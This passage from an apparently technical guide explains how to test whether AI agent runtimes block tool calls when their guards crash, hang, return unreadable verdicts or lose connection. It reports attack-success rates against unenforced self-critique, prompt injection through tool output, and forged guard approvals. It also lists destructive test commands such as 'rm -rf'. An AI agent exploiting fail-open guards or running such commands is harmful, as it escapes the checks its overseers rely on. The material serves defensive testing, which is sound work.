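Enforcement also failed when the program couldn't parse the model's verdicts. In a larger set of 200 tasks, 31.7% of attacks on Grok 4.3 still succeeded for this reason. Wang trained a separate model to interpret such verdicts. Blocking whenever the verdict is unreadable, as Claude Code's auto mode does, would be simpler but stop more harmless work.

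The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must be able to change the agent's plan. Planting instructions in a tool's output is easier for an outsider, but it succeeded in only 1.8% of runs even without enforcement.

Wang also makes a much broader claim, that p_e is close to zero in every framework tested and that no deployed framework has any of the proposed remedies. The tests covered Reflexion, ReAct, Tree of Thoughts, AutoGen and LangChain. The first three are research methods for improving a model's answers, so it isn't surprising that they don't treat self-criticism as a security control. Attacks succeeded in 50% to 83% of runs across the five, but only with enforcement off, and that figure alone doesn't show whether a flag was ignored or the review missed the attack.

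The claim is wrong about deployed software. Claude Code stops a tool call when a hook refuses it with exit code 2, and OpenClaw blocks a call when a guard refuses it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a model's criticism of its own plan stops nothing unless a builder connects it to the code that runs the tools. Even a runtime with blocking hooks can have the same gap. For example, Claude Code by default doesn't stop a tool call when a policy server replies with a 403.

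## How can builders test that failures are handled safely?

A builder who has only read a guard's settings may believe that it blocks actions when it doesn't, as with the policy server that replies with a 403. Fault injection tests this directly. The builder breaks one component on purpose and observes what the runtime does. For the command checker, a test could go like this:

1. Replace the model with a script that always gives the same replies. The first reply asks to run `rm -rf ./canary`, where `canary` is a throwaway directory.
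2. Break the checker, for example by renaming its script.
3. Run the agent loop.
4. Check whether the directory still exists, and then what the runtime recorded.

A test with a real model would be unreliable because the model might not attempt the deletion. The scripted model also receives the runtime's next request, so the test can check exactly what information a real agent would have received. Joshi adds a fake clock so that minutes of retries finish in milliseconds.

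The test has to check the directory itself because the runtime's record may be wrong. Joshi's runtime, for instance, recorded a command as aborted while the command was still running. To test payments or e-mails, a builder needs a stand-in service that keeps its own list of the requests it carried out. A resumed agent will rely on the recorded state, so the test should also restart the runtime and confirm that the blocked command still doesn't run.

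### A test table for the command checker

The table lists the results a builder should require from a checker meant to fail closed. The builder should approve shell commands in advance, as in an unattended run. Otherwise a permission prompt could stop the command, and the test would pass even though the checker had failed open.

| Fault and how to cause it | Did the command run? | What was logged | What the user saw | What the agent saw |
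| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing script: rename the file | No | A failed start, with the path | The checker is missing | Not run, because the checker couldn't start |
| Crash: make the script exit with code 1 | No | The exit code and error text | The checker crashed | Not run, because the checker crashed |
| Hang: make the script sleep past its deadline | No, not even after the deadline | A timeout and its length | The runtime is waiting, then has given up | Not run, because the checker didn't answer in time |
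| Malformed output: leave a quotation mark out of a JSON refusal | No | The raw output and the parsing error | The checker's answer was unreadable | Not run, because the answer was unreadable |
| Lost connection: run the checker as a web service and stop it during a request | No | The connection error and number of attempts | The checker is unreachable | Not run, because the connection failed |

According to its documentation, Claude Code blocks the command in all five cases only if `onFailure` is set to "block". That setting doesn't catch a script that prints a greeting before a correct JSON refusal, so the builder should test that case too.

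### Making sure that the test can fail

A test can pass because the fault never happened. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment on how agents recover from tool faults, two kinds of fault could occur only when the agent called a particular tool, so they occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. The experiment excluded every trial without a fault, which left 1,694 of 1,920. Builders should likewise have each test record whether the intended fault, such as a script crash or a dropped connection, occurred.

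A test can also pass no matter what the runtime does. Builders can check for this by deliberately removing a protection and confirming that at least one test then fails, a method known as mutation testing. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, switched off five safety mechanisms in their runtime, one at a time, and at least one of their 43 existing tests failed each time.

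They also found a check that could pass without testing anything. Their runtime can replace one outside service with another if the new one gives the expected result in every test case. The check accepted an empty set of cases because no case had failed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a similar risk in its own test system, where a mistyped server name would have silently dropped a check and could have turned a failure into a pass. None of the 76 checks had this mistake, but the researchers added a safeguard against it. A test suite should therefore compare the number of tests that ran with the number that should have run.

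### Crashes and lost replies in two runtimes

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) used fault injection to find out which parts of a runtime prevent which problems. Xu captured 96 model replies and replayed them in every trial. The tools changed records in a small local database that kept its own list of changes. The faults included invalid permissions, crashes at various points, lost replies and failed log writes. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

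When permission was invalid, the fail-open version carried out all 100 actions and the fail-closed versions carried out none. Xu built the versions to differ in this way, so the result mainly confirms that the code works. The speed measurements are more informative. On Linux, the simplest fail-closed version handled 319 actions per second, the same as the fail-open version, so failing closed did not measurably slow the system when the check was working.

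The full version also logged each action before starting it, used idempotency keys, and checked the database after a crash to see whether the action had happened. It repeated none of 200 actions after crashes and duplicate requests, while each simpler version repeated 117. When Xu removed only the database check, the runtime still repeated no actions, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes that came just after an action. In the $400 invoice example, the supplier would be paid once, but the runtime would be unable to confirm the payment.

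The full version handled only 42 actions per second on Linux. It also did not mark an action as complete without a saved record, so when Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

The trials reuse 24 constructed cases, so they test fewer distinct situations than there are trials. The study is an unreviewed preprint by one author, and the same team built both the runtime and the database used to judge it. Xu did handle missing evidence carefully, counting the first lost-reply trials as unknown because they contained no proof that the fault had occurred, then running a separate set that recorded each fault. In the new set, the simpler versions repeated 66 of 100 actions and the full version repeated none.

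Waghmare and Sufi tested a harder case, in which the runtime can send the same action to a second supplier. When the first supplier acted but its reply was lost, always retrying with the second supplier repeated the action in all 50 cases. Their own runtime stopped and reported an uncertain outcome. It also stopped in 50 cases where the first supplier had done nothing and a retry would have been safe, because a timeout doesn't show whether the supplier acted.

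They then killed the runtime after an action had taken effect and restarted it with the suppliers in the opposite order. The runtime repeated the action in all 20 runs when it kept its records only in memory, and in 5 of 20 when it kept them on disk. In those five runs, it went back to the right supplier, but the supplier didn't recognise the request as a repeat. The runtime and the supplier therefore both need to keep a record.

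### Joshi's test of his own runtime

Joshi's catalogue turns 30 design decisions into 83 clauses that a test can check. He tags 56 of them Tested, 12 Believed and 15 Open.

Most of the evidence comes from scripted model providers. Joshi records everything observable in each scenario, including requests, events and exit codes, and later runs must match the recording. He then plants small mistakes in a copy of the code to see whether the comparison detects them. When he swapped the order of two parallel results, 20 scenarios failed. If no scenario detects a planted mistake, a scenario is missing.

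The recordings also show that ordinary tests aren't enough, because a test suite that triggers no failures may never reach code that runs only after a failure. The function that runs a turn has 62 exits. One group of 65 general scenarios reached only 16 of them, while 150 scenarios built around faults reached 61.

Joshi then applied a 30-item checklist, one item per decision, to his runtime. Eleven items passed, 14 failed, and 5 were untested. Eight of the 14 failed items belong to decisions whose core clause is tagged Tested. The tag covers only that clause, but an item fails if any tested part of it fails. For example, one core clause requires the runtime to record exactly one reason for ending a turn, and this clause passed. The item also requires that the runtime never present a cut-off reply as complete. It failed because the runtime stored a partial reply as a finished answer when the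 scripted provider closed the connection without the usual end marker.

The tags and the checklist results also come from different tests. Joshi took the tags from notes on his test suite. For the checklist, he did new runs in a mode that handles a single job from the command line, using a connection type that isn't the program's main one. He ran most scenarios once.

Joshi wrote the program, the checklist and the scoring rule, and nobody else scored the results. He could easily have overlooked the same case when writing the code and when writing its test. His scoring also involved judgement, since he had rated four of the failed items more favourably in his raw notes. The program, scenarios and test scripts aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The 14 failures are more convincing than the 11 passes because he had little reason to invent faults in his own product. But the totals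 aren't a failure rate for agent runtimes, or even for his, because one observation can count as a failure on several items.

### Wrong answers and faults nobody listed

All five rows of the test table cover faults that the runtime can detect, so a checker that approves `rm -r -f` would pass every row. Agents also have more trouble with bad data from tools than with tool failures. In *AgentCheck* (2026), which tests agents by injecting faults, five agent configurations passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 runs for each kind of tool failure, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each kind of bad data.

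Reading the logs afterwards doesn't solve this. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the records of 250 runs with injected faults and asked what had gone wrong. In 25 of the runs, a guard had recorded "pass" for a request it should have blocked, and the forged approval looked exactly like a real one. Each model listed this fault among its top three guesses in at most one of those 25 runs. Most of the models were small, but the largest, DeepSeek-v4-pro, did no better.

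To find the checker's wrong verdicts, a builder can generate thousands of variations on a delete command, run each in a disposable container, and compare the checker's verdict with whether the files disappeared. This follows Joshi's advice to test for "two readers" errors by giving both components the same generated inputs. If the generator combines options freely, the test would find the `rm -r -f` case even if nobody had thought of it.

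Faults that nobody listed are harder to test for. Joshi suggests a test that goes through every registered tool, command and setting, and fails if any has no declared rule. A new tool that can delete files then fails the test until someone decides how to check it. But this finds only unlisted components, not unlisted ways for a known component to fail.

A scripted model also can't improvise. After a block, a real agent may try another command or tool, so a builder should repeat the most important tests with a real model. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that those runs need careful interpretation. For example, a faulty tool may report the wrong stock level in two runs, and the agent may repeat the number to a customer both times. The agent ignored evidence only if it had seen the correct figure before replying.

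### Checks while the agent is in use

A test before release can't detect a script that someone deletes a month later. Three further checks can run alongside the agent.

At start-up, the runtime can send the guard a forbidden command that would do no harm if it ran, such as `rm -rf` on an empty temporary directory. If the guard doesn't refuse it, the runtime shouldn't start an unattended run. The command must take the same route as a real tool call, because calling the script directly wouldn't detect a hook registered for the wrong tool name or an unquoted path like the one in issue 81458. If the guard fails closed, the runtime also blocks the test command when the guard's script is missing, so the runtime should confirm that the guard itself returned the refusal and that the guard allows `ls`.

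The next check is an alarm that goes off when a guard has gone too long without returning a verdict. It works better if it counts actions instead of minutes, because an hour without a verdict is normal when the agent has only been reading files, but 20 shell commands without one is not. The alarm should run in a separate process so that a frozen runtime can't stop it. There is little published work on this. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a rule-enforcing layer for robots, concludes that such a layer needs its own watchdog but leaves building one to future work.

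Finally, the runtime should count the actions that ran without a completed check. If the tool runner started 200 shell commands in a day and the log contains a completed approval for 188 of them, 12 ran unchecked. If the guard is supposed to fail closed, any unchecked action is a bug. The list of commands should come from the tool runner or the operating system, not from the hook dispatcher, which has no record of a hook it never matched. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle in their audits of agent runtimes, using only evidence from records the agents can't alter.

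Builders can also review the commands on which the guard failed, whether they ran or not, to estimate q, the share that are harmful. If none of n such commands is harmful, q is below 3/n with 95% confidence, provided the commands are typical. To show that q is under the earlier threshold of 1 in 2,500, a builder would need about 7,500 failed checks with no harmful commands. Few builders will have that many, so most can't justify letting a deletion guard fail open just because nothing has gone wrong yet.
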